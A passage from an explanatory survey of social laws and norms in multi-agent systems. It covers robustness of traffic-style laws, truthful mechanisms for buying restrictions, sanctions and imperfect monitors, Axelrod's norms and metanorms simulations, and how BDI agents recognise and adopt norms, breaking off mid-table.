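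A designer should compare laws by α·Eᵢ, not by α alone. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour would make a road very robust, but drivers would expect to make little progress.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this on grids two cells wide, where two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. Each has many equally short routes, so their solo plans may collide and α is low. If the law requires both to travel clockwise and to change rows only at the last possible point, α rises to 1 as long as every move succeeds. When moves can fail, no law they tried in this basic version of the grid guarantees the full expected reward.

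They also tried a law against fast driving. Fast moves cost 1 but sometimes miss their target, while slow moves cost 2 and never miss. When fast moves succeeded 60% or 80% of the time, the law helped agents who passed each other in opposite lanes and made no difference to agents driving side by side in the same direction. For agents swapping corners clockwise, it helped on short grids but hurt on long ones, where the extra cost of driving slowly adds up.

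These agents maximise expected reward, so the complaint about excessive caution does not apply to them. However, α-robustness measures how well agents do if everyone obeys the law, not whether an agent would gain by breaking it. Fernandez and colleagues leave incentives, and the automatic design of laws for such settings, to later work.

### Optimal laws and private costs

An optimal law has the highest net benefit, which is the value the designer puts on the properties the law achieves minus what its restrictions cost the agents. But only the agents know these costs, and an agent that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate them.

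Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, treat the design of a social law as an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents. Each agent reports its cost of giving up one action, and the designer knows only the probability distribution of the true costs. The mechanism picks the law with the greatest value after subtracting an adjusted cost x + F(x)/f(x) for each forbidden action, where x is the reported cost, F(x) is the probability that the true cost is at most x, and f is its density. The added term F(x)/f(x) accounts for the extra money the designer must pay to keep reports honest.

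For example, a single robot's cost per forbidden action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so a reported cost of x gives an adjusted cost of 2x. Forbidding one action is worth 14 to the designer, and forbidding two is worth 20. If the robot truthfully reports a cost of 2, forbidding one action scores 14 − 4 = 10 and forbidding two scores 20 − 8 = 12, so the law forbids two. It would forbid only one if the reported cost were between 3 and 7, and none if it were above 7. The robot is paid the sum of these thresholds, 3 + 7 = 10, and its real cost is 4, so it gains 6. If it had claimed a cost of 4, the law would have forbidden one action and the robot would have been paid 7, gaining only 5.

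Wu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is always best for an agent, that honest agents can expect not to lose by taking part, and that no other mechanism with these properties gives the designer a higher expected profit. Finding the best law is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above, so they translate the problem into an integer linear program that standard solvers can handle. They also assume that an agent loses the same amount from every restriction, so in their model forbidding an action the agent never uses harms it as much as forbidding one it depends on.

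Wu and colleagues call the resulting laws self-enforcing because agents gain by taking part. That gain gives agents a reason to accept the deal, but not to keep it. If the robot takes its 10 and then uses both forbidden actions anyway, it gains another 4, unless somebody is watching and can withhold the money.

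## Sanctions and monitoring that make a law enforceable

If no stable law reaches the desired payoff, a designer can lower the target or change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the law "cooperate" is unstable because each agent gains by breaking it. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) extends Tennenholtz's theory by adding a control system that monitors the agents and changes their payoffs through sanctions, so that obeying the same law can become worthwhile.

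### The normative system as agent 0

Boella and van der Torre add the normative system to the game as a third player, agent 0. Its set of strategies, R, consists of the control systems available to it, such as "do nothing" or "fine every robot that enters on red". The payoffs of the other two agents now depend on all three players' choices. For example, U₁(r, s, t) is what agent 1 gets when agent 0 uses control system r, agent 1 plays s and agent 2 plays t. Once agent 0 has chosen r, agents 1 and 2 face an ordinary two-player game, and Tennenholtz's definitions apply to it as before.

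A social law is **enforceable** if at least one control system in R makes it quasi-stable, so that no agent can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other obeys. It is **enforced** if the control system in use makes it quasi-stable. For example, a speed limit may be enforceable because the town owns a speed camera, but it isn't enforced while the camera is off.

Whether a law is enforceable depends heavily on what R contains. If agent 0 could see everything and impose any fine, every useful law would be enforceable, because a large enough fine makes any forbidden strategy unattractive. The definition therefore excludes a useful law only when agent 0 can't see everything or is limited in the penalties it can impose. Neither definition includes a payoff for agent 0, so both rest on the assumption that it will carry out the punishments it has chosen.

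Boella and van der Torre separate the choice of a law from the choice of a control system, and point out that the second choice has its own computational problems. The number of control systems doubles with every action that agent 0 may either monitor or ignore, so it can grow as quickly as the number of possible laws. Each control system also produces a different game.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a sanction

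In Boella and van der Torre's example, the control system lowers the payoff of an agent that defects alone from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay as they were:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The sanction makes no outcome of the original game better for either agent, and it makes two outcomes worse for one of them. Even so, both agents can benefit from it. An agent whose partner cooperates now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the law "cooperate" is quasi-stable. As long as both agents obey, the sanction doesn't reduce their payoffs, because it only affects outcomes they no longer have a reason to bring about.

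Boella and van der Torre do not mention that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. An agent whose partner defects gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. Checking for quasi-stability does not detect this equilibrium, because the check assumes that the other agent obeys. Even with the sanction, each agent's maximin value is still 2, and an agent can guarantee itself that payoff only by defecting.

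The sanction therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to the driving game, where each agent wants to do what the other does. Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will cooperate with probability x. Cooperating gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, and defecting gives it 2. Agent 1 does better by cooperating only if x is greater than one half, and the table does not give the value of x.

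Under a different control system, agent 0 could take 2 points from every defector, including those that defect together. Each agent would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. It would get 3 points instead of 2 if the other cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defected. Any fine above 1 point has this effect, provided that agent 0 can punish both agents at once. It could not do so if, for instance, it learned of defections only from victims' complaints and defectors never complained about each other.

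### Changing the law step by step

Once a control system is in place, the next change starts from the game with its sanctions included. In the example, a designer might first sanction lone defectors, find that the agents still defect together, and then extend the sanction to all defectors, while keeping the law "cooperate" the same.

In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre recommend that a designer first specify which states the system should avoid and then decide how to avoid them, so that one method can replace another without changing the norms. They accept that a designer should consider the available methods when choosing a norm, because a norm that nobody obeys can undermine trust in the whole normative system.

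A designer can also change the norms while keeping the enforcement method. Suppose a warehouse robot loses its charging slot if it commits a violation. If the manager then makes leaving the cold store open a violation, the existing penalty covers it immediately. Grossi and colleagues describe this as quicker than removing the old enforcement rules and building new ones.

However, the steps can interfere with one another. If a later law guaranteed every robot a charging slot, it would remove the penalty that enforces all the earlier laws, and laws that had been quasi-stable might no longer be. Grossi and colleagues mention this kind of disruption but leave its analysis to future work. Until that analysis exists, a designer has to recheck the old laws after every change.

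### What a monitor can see

The sanctioned game above assumes that agent 0 always notices a lone defector. Suppose instead that it notices a defection with probability p and then takes f points from the defector. An agent whose partner cooperates expects 4 − pf from defecting and gets 3 from cooperating. If it maximises its expected payoff, it has no reason to defect as long as

pf ≥ 1.

A penalty of 1 is enough to deter defection if agent 0 detects every case. If it detects only one in ten, the penalty has to be at least 10.

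Higher penalties can make up for less monitoring within limits, because an agent can only lose what it has. Grossi and colleagues also warn that very high sanctions leave no additional penalty to deter an agent that has already broken a norm. For example, a robot that loses its whole operating licence for entering a crossing on red has no further reason to avoid blocking the crossing.

Large penalties are also costly when the monitor makes mistakes. *Monitoring norms*, a survey of the subject, reports that some methods assume monitors that can err, while others assume accurate monitors that can observe only part of what happens. The calculation so far covers the accurate kind. Now suppose that agent 0 also punishes an obedient agent with probability w. Cooperating then yields 3 − wf, and the condition becomes

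(p − w)f ≥ 1.

If p is 0.5 and w is 0.25, the penalty must be at least 4. At that level, an obedient agent loses an average of 1 point to false accusations and is left with 2. The agents would obey the law but be no better off than if both had defected without it.

Tennenholtz's cautious agents, by contrast, look only at the worst case. If inspections are always possible, defecting guarantees only 4 − f, so a penalty of 1 is enough however small p is. But if false accusations are possible, cooperating guarantees only 3 − f, which is less than 4 − f for every f, so no penalty of this kind works.

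Partial observation can also force a designer to choose a broader law. Suppose robots may take any battery except the emergency one, but the sensor records only that a robot has taken a battery. The designer cannot use fines to deter violations without also punishing obedient robots. The designer could instead forbid robots to take any batteries themselves and have a separate machine hand them out. The sensor can detect breaches of this law, but the law restricts robots more than their safety requires. A better inference method would sometimes make the broader law unnecessary. For example, if a later count shows that the emergency battery is missing and only one robot has visited the rack, the monitor can infer that this robot took it.

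### Preventing violations or punishing them

A designer who cannot rely on detection may prefer to make the forbidden action impossible, as a railway does with a ticket barrier. Computer scientists call this regimentation. Grossi and colleagues compare it with enforcement by drawing the agents' choices as a tree. Each branch is an action, and some branches lead to states that count as violations. Regimentation removes those branches, while enforcement keeps them and changes the payoffs at the ends of the tree's branches.

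In their example, a robot arm moves blocks, and the designer doesn't want it to drag a block that has others on top. At first the arm gets a payoff of 1 for dragging the stack and 0 for moving the top block properly. Regimentation removes the option of dragging. Enforcement reverses the two payoffs, so the arm can still drag the stack but would be irrational to do so.

Regimentation makes a system more predictable, but Grossi and colleagues note the common view that regimentation makes it less flexible and less efficient. A designer cannot foresee every circumstance, and under enforcement an agent can still break a norm when obeying it would be disastrous. For some obligations, such as returning a library book on time, enforcement is the only option.

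Grossi and colleagues propose an intermediate method called a retarded precondition. The system lets an agent act, checks the result and reverses the action if the result is unacceptable. Suppose a rule forbids throwing a six. To regiment this rule beforehand, the system would have to ban all dice throws, but if it checks afterwards, it can allow every throw and cancel the sixes. Databases handle conflicting updates this way. The method requires reversible actions, so it would suit a rule about where agents place blocks better than a rule against breaking them.

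In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) works out what a designer can achieve by disabling actions. The agents act for an unlimited number of steps, and each has a goal that the resulting history either fulfils or does not. A norm can disable different actions at different steps, depending on what has happened so far. The designer may want the norm to create an equilibrium with a desired property, or to remove every equilibrium that lacks it.

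In one example, two agents share files. Each can upload data at any step, and the other automatically downloads it one step later. Each agent wants to keep receiving downloads forever. The designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads, which would overload the system. Some equilibria already avoid them, such as one in which the agents take turns uploading, but in another both agents upload at every step. A norm that bans the first agent from uploading at odd steps and the second from uploading at even steps removes all the equilibria with simultaneous downloads.

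The norm doesn't make the agents share anything, though. Each benefits only from the other's uploads, so if neither ever uploads, neither gains by starting. Never uploading was an equilibrium before the norm and remains one afterwards, and it satisfies the designer's condition because there are no downloads to coincide. As in the sanctioned prisoner's dilemma, the agents can follow the rules of the new game and still end up in its worst equilibrium. To prevent this, the designer would have to include continued sharing in the desired property.

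Perelli proves that if the designer can disable any action, some norm always creates an equilibrium, even in a game that had none. A norm can also guarantee any property that the agents could bring about by acting together. In the proof, the designer picks a history that has the property and, at each step, disables every action except those that produce that history. The agents have only one course of action left, so none of them can gain by switching. This is a strong result about prevention, but the norm in the proof leaves the agents no decisions to make.

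Perelli therefore also considers designers with limited resources. In one version, making it possible to disable an action uses resources once. In another, each disabling uses energy from a store that has a maximum capacity and refills by a fixed amount at each step. In both versions, deciding whether a norm can create at least one equilibrium with the desired property is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential. Perelli's method for giving every equilibrium the property can take triply exponential time.

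### Who punishes the punishers?

If violations remain possible, somebody has to punish them. Grossi and colleagues replace automatic sanctions with an enforcer, an agent that can punish or reward the robot arm after each move. The enforcer has norms of its own: it must punish violations and must reward obedience. With suitable payoffs, both agents comply. The arm's payoff comes first in this table:

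| | Enforcer breaks its norms | Enforcer follows its norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm breaks its norm** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Arm obeys** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer always gets 1 for following its norms and 0 for breaking them, so it follows them, and the arm then does best by obeying. This is the only equilibrium. But something has to provide the enforcer's payoffs. If punishing lowered its payoff and it got nothing in return, it would not punish violations, and the arm would drag the stack again.

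The designer could appoint a second enforcer to supervise the first, but the second would need norms and incentives too. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this regress ends only if at some level the designer regiments all the norms or enforces them automatically. They also cite Boella and van der Torre, who argue instead that enforcers can supervise one another if they don't collude.

In a group without official enforcers, any member can punish, but punishing also hurts the punisher, so each would rather leave it to someone else. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his norms game, 20 agents take turns choosing whether to defect. A defector gains 3 and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so if everyone defects once, each agent ends up with 3 − 19 = −16.

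Each time an agent has an opportunity to defect, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other agent will see the defection. An agent's strategy consists of its boldness and its vengefulness, each set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. It defects if its boldness is greater than S, and if it sees a defection, it punishes the defector with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the defector's by 9. If all 19 other agents were fully vengeful, a defector could expect to lose 9 × 19 × S = 171S, so defecting would be worthwhile only if S were below about 1.8%.

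After four rounds, the most successful agents each leave two copies of their strategy to the next generation and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse, because punishers lose points that the others keep, so vengefulness declines and boldness then rises.

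Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. In the metanorms game, any of the other 18 agents that notices such a failure can punish it. Each punishment takes 9 points from the agent that let the defection pass, and the punisher loses 2. The chance of being noticed is again S, and an agent's vengefulness determines how likely it is to carry out either kind of punishment. The agents established the norm against defection in all five of Axelrod's runs.

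Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran each game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses in the first game. In the metanorms game, they too found the norm in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued.

They attribute this to the norm's own success, which removes the incentive to punish. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and an agent that ignores such a defection is just as unlikely to be caught. If everyone else is fully vengeful, ignoring a defection avoids a loss of 2 but brings an expected loss of 9 × 18 × S = 162S, so an agent does better by ignoring it roughly whenever S is below 1.2%. When there are no defections at all, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff and can drift downwards by chance.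 If a bold agent appears after vengefulness has drifted far enough, nobody stops it and the norm collapses.

A mathematical version of the game has two stable states, one in which every agent is fully vengeful and hardly ever defects, and one in which everyone defects and nobody punishes. Metanorms therefore leave the same kind of problem as the sanction in the prisoner's dilemma. Galan and Izquierdo also found that modest changes to the simulation have a large effect on which state the agents reach:

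| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | The norm collapses much sooner, and recovers less often |
| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers divided by 10 | The norm collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly, and in the long run almost always |

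The third result is surprising because it means that a stronger temptation to defect helps the norm. When agents have more to gain, they accept a slightly higher risk to defect, so others see more defections and can catch those who fail to punish them. The second result is more damaging to Axelrod's conclusion. In his version, an agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalties more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about the lateness.

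Axelrod believed that the metanorm needed a single level of vengefulness to govern both the punishment of defectors and the punishment of agents who fail to punish them. Otherwise, he thought, agents could stop punishing non-punishers and later stop punishing defectors. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, tested this by letting the two levels evolve separately. The norm held just as well over 100 runs, and the agents' readiness to punish non-punishers settled about 40% below their readiness to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo had predicted that the norm would not survive in the long term if the two levels were separate. These results don't refute that prediction, because Prietula and Conway stopped their runs at 1,000 generations, and the collapses in Galan and Izquierdo's work took much longer to become the usual outcome.

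Prietula and Conway also studied two groups of unequal power, a strong group of 20 agents and a weak group of 10. Defecting hurt only the other group, whose members could punish the defector, but a punishment from a weak agent lowered a strong agent's payoff by 3 instead of 9. Agents that failed to punish could be punished only by their own group. When each agent had a single level of vengefulness, neither group developed an effective norm against defecting. When each agent had two levels of vengefulness that could evolve separately, the strong group learned to punish the weak group's defections, and average boldness in the weak group fell to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 7. The strong group went on defecting as much as before because the weak group could do little to stop it.

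## How a single agent recognises and accepts a norm

A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent knows about the norm and considers it when deciding what to do. Game-theoretic models assume this, because their agents know the law from the start. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum instead describe what happens inside one agent between hearing of a norm and obeying it. The agent comes to believe that the norm exists, decides whether to make fulfilling it a goal, and later decides whether to act on that goal.

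### How an agent gets new goals

The account starts from a general rule about goals, which Dignum and Conte (1998), in *Intentional agents and goal formation*, had worked out. In simplified notation:

GOAL(x, q) ∧ BEL(x, p serves q) → CANDIDATE(x, p)

If agent x has the goal q and believes that p would help to achieve q, then p becomes a candidate goal for x. For example, if a robot wants a full battery and believes that reaching the dock would help, then reaching the dock becomes a candidate goal. The robot might not pursue this goal if it has more urgent things to do or knows of a nearer socket.

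The new goal lasts only as long as the reasons behind it. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) gives the example of someone who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because they expect sun. If they stop expecting sun, they no longer want to go.

The rule also protects the agent's autonomy, since nobody else can insert a goal directly. A manager who wants a robot to shut the loading door has to convince it that doing so serves a goal it already has.

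Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, uses the term "goal adoption" for cases where an agent takes on a goal because it believes another agent has that goal. The motive is occasionally altruistic, but more often it is instrumental, as when a baker feeds customers to get paid. It can also be cooperative, when two agents need each other to reach the same goal. An agent may gain by cheating in an exchange, but in strict cooperation it would defeat its own goal by cheating.

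### Recognising a norm

An agent has a normative belief when it believes that a norm exists and is in force. This can be written BEL(x, O(X, a)), which means that x believes the members of group X ought to do a. Andrighetto and colleagues add the beliefs that the norm applies to x and that breaking or obeying it brings sanctions or rewards. An agent must believe that the norm exists and applies to it before it can comply, but it need not believe in any sanction.

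Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum describe two ways an agent can recognise a new norm. The easier is to derive it from a norm it already knows. If a robot knows that it must keep fire exits clear and learns that door 4 is a fire exit, it can conclude that it must keep door 4 clear.

An agent sometimes has to examine a norm's issuer before accepting the norm. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, by López y López, Luck and d’Inverno, lists the grounds for rejection that earlier researchers had proposed. The issuer may have no authority, the norm may fall outside the issuer's competence, the addressees may not be under its authority, or the circumstances may be wrong. The issuer may also be serving its own interests, or may not intend the norm to benefit the group.

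If a traffic program orders all robots to stay out of aisle 3, a robot can check whether the program is entitled to issue traffic rules, whether aisle 3 belongs to its area and whether it has authority over visiting robots as well as the warehouse's own. If the robot believes that the program issued the order only to clear a path for its owner's machines, the order is not a norm, just as the order of the car owner in a hurry is not. The robot might still obey as a favour or for fear of a collision.

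Castelfranchi adds that a norm must be impersonal. Whoever issues or enforces it does not act in their own name, and it applies to the addressee only as a member of a class. This distinguishes a police officer from a prince's hired thug, even if both demand the same thing. *The Mental Path of Norms* (Conte and Castelfranchi, 2006) uses the idea of an impersonal command to connect norms with conventions.

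López y López and colleagues think the test of motives is too strict. They describe a businessman who sets up a company to make a profit and issues most of its rules to that end. The employees know whose interests the rules serve, yet they adopt them as long as they want to keep their jobs. The example shows that people can have good reasons to follow rules that benefit someone else. An issuer's motives are also hard to discover. But the original test rules out only commands that serve *nothing but* the issuer's private interest. The company's rules could still pass, because they also keep the employees in work.

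### From belief to acceptance

Believing in a norm is never enough to make an agent follow it. A tax evader may know the tax rules well and fully accept that they apply to everyone. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that norms usually require something burdensome, so the agent needs a goal that gives it a reason to accept the burden.

The acceptance rule supplies this goal:

BEL(x, O(X, a)) ∧ GOAL(x, q) ∧ BEL(x, ALL(X, a) serves q) → NGOAL(x, ALL(X, a))

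ALL(X, a) means that every member of X does what the norm requires. If x recognises the norm, has some goal q, and believes that compliance by all the norm's addressees would serve q, then x adopts the normative goal that they all comply. This is the goal-generation rule with ALL(X, a) in place of p and the added condition that x recognises the norm.

For instance, a robot recognises a speed limit in the aisles. It wants to avoid collisions and believes there will be fewer if every robot drives slowly. It therefore accepts the speed limit and gains the goal that all robots, including itself, keep to it.

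Because the goal covers everyone, acceptance affects how an agent reacts to others. Castelfranchi argues that an agent that has adopted a norm is disappointed as well as surprised when somebody breaks it, and may start to watch and punish others. The acceptance rule thus gives a reason for vengefulness, which in Axelrod's simulations was simply a number that could rise or fall.

Under this rule, a robot can accept a norm and still not obey it, because it may believe that its goal would be served equally well if only the *other* robots obeyed. In the task that needed eight robots out of ten, all ten could accept the norm and three could still stay away, leaving one too few for the task. Whether they do depends partly on what they expect of one another.

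An agent can also refuse to accept a norm without making it disappear. Castelfranchi observes that people may refuse to do what a norm requires but cannot cancel the duty, and that they may acknowledge the authority behind it even while they disobey. In the social delegation cycle, by contrast, agents judge a norm that they are still trying to create, and the attempt fails if they reject it.

### Compliance, internalisation and imitation

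Several robots may drive slowly down the same aisle for different reasons:

| Robot | Reason for driving slowly | Needs to believe in the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the norm and complies | It wants fewer collisions and thinks that general obedience will prevent them | Yes |
| Has internalised the norm | Driving slowly itself serves its goals, for example by saving its battery | No longer |
| Imitates | The robot in front is driving slowly | No |

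After accepting a norm, an agent decides separately whether to comply with it. In Castelfranchi's version, acceptance turns a belief into a goal, and the decision to comply turns the goal into an intention. The agent can still fail by accident, so a robot with faulty brakes may break the speed limit while trying to keep to it.

Castelfranchi defines adoption as having a goal because another agent has it, but admits in a footnote that this might also cover imitation, where an agent thinks "since you want it, so do I". A robot that races another to the last charging slot has copied the other robot's goal but isn't helping it. Castelfranchi therefore suggests a stricter definition, in which the adopting agent has the goal that *the other agent* gets what it wants.

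An agent accepts a norm when its goal is served only if agents in general obey the norm. It internalises the norm when the required act serves its goal by itself, which gives it a reason to perform the act whatever the others do. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who quits because of an anti-smoking norm and finds after a few days that food tastes better. The pleasure of eating is now a reason not to smoke, and it would remain one if the norm were abolished.

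Researchers use "internalisation" in several other ways. Andrighetto and colleagues usually use it in a stronger sense, to mean that following the norm has become an end in itself. For Morris-Martin and colleagues, an agent internalises a norm as soon as it stores a representation of it, before deciding whether to adopt it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses the word for the stage at which agents use adopted norms in their decisions. In *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Neumann (2010) holds that internalisation separates regulation by norms from mere coercion. That claim makes little sense if internalising a norm only means storing it, since an agent can also store a threat.

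A norm can also become a habit. Most drivers stop at a red light without thinking about the law. Some researchers have described internalisation as learning not to think about norms, but Andrighetto and colleagues object that a driver can take back control when a police officer waves the traffic through. Castelfranchi makes a similar point about a driver waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind. The driver remembers that crossing is forbidden and may decide that it is better to cross anyway, a choice that a robot with only the rule "red light, stop" would not have.

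### Accepting a norm and still breaking it

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum give the example of a driver who accepts a traffic norm but is stuck in the middle of a junction. The driver has the normative goal but cannot act on it. Castelfranchi calls this material impossibility and lists it among several reasons for dropping a normative goal.

The same driver illustrates the other reasons. If the norm is to keep junctions clear and the only way out is through a red light, two accepted norms conflict and the driver has to break one. If the driver could have waited before the junction but was taking an injured passenger to hospital, another goal outweighed the normative one. Castelfranchi says this comparison involves the likelihood and severity of punishment, the value the agent places on respecting the norm, its feelings about a violation and the harm the violation would do. Finally, the driver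 may decide that the norm does not apply, perhaps because they are driving a bus and buses are exempt.

An observer who sees only a blocked junction cannot tell whether the driver blocking it accepts the norm of keeping it clear. The difference shows up later, when a driver who accepts the norm will probably leave the junction as soon as possible and still expect others to keep it clear.

### Is acceptance always self-interested?

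According to the acceptance rule, an agent accepts a norm only if doing so serves one of its own goals. This seems to exclude an agent that accepts a norm simply because it is right.

An agent's own goals need not be selfish, which gives it one reason to accept a norm. A robot with the goal that no person gets hurt can accept a speed limit for the sake of people it will never meet. Goals can also express values. *Emergence and Enforcement of Social behavior* (Dignum and Dignum, 2009) describes people who obey a speed limit if they agree with the motive behind it, and readily break it if they don't, whatever most others think. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) calls agents "value-aware" if they can reason about the values that a norm supports and use this reasoning to help create or revise norms.

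This still makes the norm a means to something else. Castelfranchi, one of the three researchers behind the original account, later argued that ideal obedience comes from respect for the authority and its norms. People who issue norms want this kind of obedience and regard sanctions as second best, for when respect fails. He calls it a paradox that parents and officials punish people partly to teach them to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

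He illustrates the importance of motives with a pregnant woman who asks for a seat on a bus where no official rule entitles her to one. If another passenger gives up the seat out of pity, or for two dollars, she gets to sit down, but the passenger has not acknowledged her right to the seat. She owes gratitude for a kindness, but if she had a right to the seat, the passenger would have wronged her by refusing.

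The acceptance rule can account for this kind of obedience if "respect legitimate norms" counts as one of the agent's goals. Everyone fulfilling a recognised norm automatically serves that goal, so an agent with this goal will accept every norm it recognises. Castelfranchi describes respect for authority as a non-instrumental goal, so his argument is consistent with the rule but changes which goal leads the agent to accept a norm.

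The problem with this defence is that if theorists may add whatever goal is needed to explain why an agent accepted a norm, the rule cannot be wrong, but they also cannot use it to predict anything. The rule becomes informative again when the goals are known beforehand, as they are when a programmer has written them into a robot.

Another reply appeals to internal rewards. An agent may feel guilt, regret or a loss of self-esteem after breaking a norm, even if nobody finds out. Castelfranchi points out that no outside monitor can match this kind of control, since people can hardly hide their actions from themselves. *Noe* (2021) describes a simple version in software agents, which appraise whether they have satisfied or violated a norm and include the resulting self-directed emotions in their decisions.

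Internal rewards help explain why people behave well when they are alone. Andrighetto and colleagues cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People considered fairness even when nobody was observing them. But an agent that obeys to avoid feeling guilty is still avoiding a penalty, so its obedience can still be called self-interested. Castelfranchi therefore treats obeying to avoid sanctions, whether internal or external, as less than ideal.

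Obedience for its own sake is also dangerous. In Castelfranchi's example, a child brushes its teeth to please its mother, without understanding tooth decay. He thinks citizens often obey a government in the same way, and will always have to take some norms on trust because nobody can understand the purpose of them all. He acknowledges that they therefore cannot be sure whether a norm serves the common good or the legislators' interests. The test of motives in norm recognition offers some protection, but only to an agent that can tell when the authority is abusing its position.

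### Adopting norms by joining a society

To program an agent that accepts norms, a designer has to replace "serves one of its goals" with something a computer can work out. López y López and colleagues do this by making adoption depend mainly on membership of a society. Their agents adopt a new norm if four conditions hold:

- The agent is one of the norm's addressees.
- It has not already adopted the norm.
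- A recognised authority issued the norm.
- The agent has a reason to stay in the society.

An agent joins a society if the goals that benefit from membership are at least as important as the goals that its new responsibilities would hinder. It may stay for the same reason, or because of its ties to other members. It may have a promise left to keep, owe a favour to a member who helped it without reward or threat, or belong to a group in which another member needs help. It may also stay because another member could damage one of its important goals if the agent left.

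This lets an agent accept a norm that serves none of its goals directly. For example, a search program agrees to respect confidentiality so that it can use a private database. It may gain nothing from the other users' discretion, but members must accept the norm to get access. Under the rule of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, the program would accept the norm only if general compliance with that particular norm served one of its goals.

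*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, gives a fuller version of the framework. It adds that the first three conditions are enough for an agent to adopt a norm as an end, and that the fourth shows the agent made the decision autonomously. The model therefore allows unconditional acceptance, but not as a fully free choice.

An agent that adopts a norm may still break it. One strategy for deciding whether to comply, called "pressured", compares what the agent would lose by complying with what it would lose by being punished. Suppose a norm requires a robot to give way in an aisle, which would delay a delivery of importance 5. If the punishment would take away a charging slot of importance 8, the robot obeys. If the slot has an importance of only 3, the robot breaks the norm and drops the goal that the punishment will make impossible.

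The strategy also covers norms that conflict with none of the agent's goals. A pressured agent obeys such a norm if a punishment threatens one of its goals, and otherwise rejects it. For example, a pressured robot would reject a norm to close a door if nobody would punish it for leaving the door open, even if closing it would not interfere with the robot's goals.

### Normative BDI agents

Many agent programs use a BDI architecture, which represents an agent's beliefs, its desires and the intentions it has committed to. Programmers have added norms to this architecture in various ways. Some agents always obey norms, even at the expense of their own goals. BOID agents, developed by Broersen and colleagues, have a separate component for obligations and settle conflicts between components by a fixed order of priority. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty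 in Dynamic Environments*, consider such methods too rigid for agents that cannot be certain about their surroundings. They also object that López y López's agents have no motive to comply with a norm unless they know it is enforced.

Their own design, called n-BDI, gives each belief and desire a degree between 0 and 1. It adds one component to store the norms the agent knows and another to store those that currently apply. In their example, a fireman is searching a burning building. A norm with no sanction or reward attached obliges firemen to abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. The fireman decides in four steps.

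1. **How important is the norm?** Three experts rate its importance, or "salience", at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The fireman gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others. The weights are 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675, and the weighted average is 0.64.
2. **Does it apply now?** The fireman is certain of being a fireman, but believes only to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky. The norm's relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
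3. **Is it worth obeying?** If the fireman leaves, the chance of surviving is 0.5. If the fireman stays, the chance of saving another victim is 0.25. Both outcomes have a desirability of 1, while leaving and staying have none in themselves. Each side of the comparison is an average weighted by probability:

   Obeying: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33

   Violating: (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20

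The willingness to obey is the difference, 0.13.
4. **How strong is the new desire?** The willingness exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the fireman forms a desire to leave with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04. The desire is weak, but in the example it is enough to replace the intention to continue the rescue.

Because the third step uses averages, a small extra reward for obeying can make the agent less willing to obey. Suppose the fire service offered a certain reward for leaving, with a desirability of 0.2. The average for obeying would become (0 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 2.5 = 0.28, and willingness would fall from 0.13 to 0.08. Adding up the expected benefits instead of averaging them would avoid this.

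Criado and colleagues tested the design on simulated buildings with randomly placed victims and a spreading fire. They compared n-BDI firemen with one that ignored the norm and one that left whenever the share of burning squares around it passed a fixed limit. Victim figures are relative to the average number that the fireman that ignored the norm could rescue, and success is the product of the two survival rates.

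| Fireman | Victims rescued | Fireman survives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
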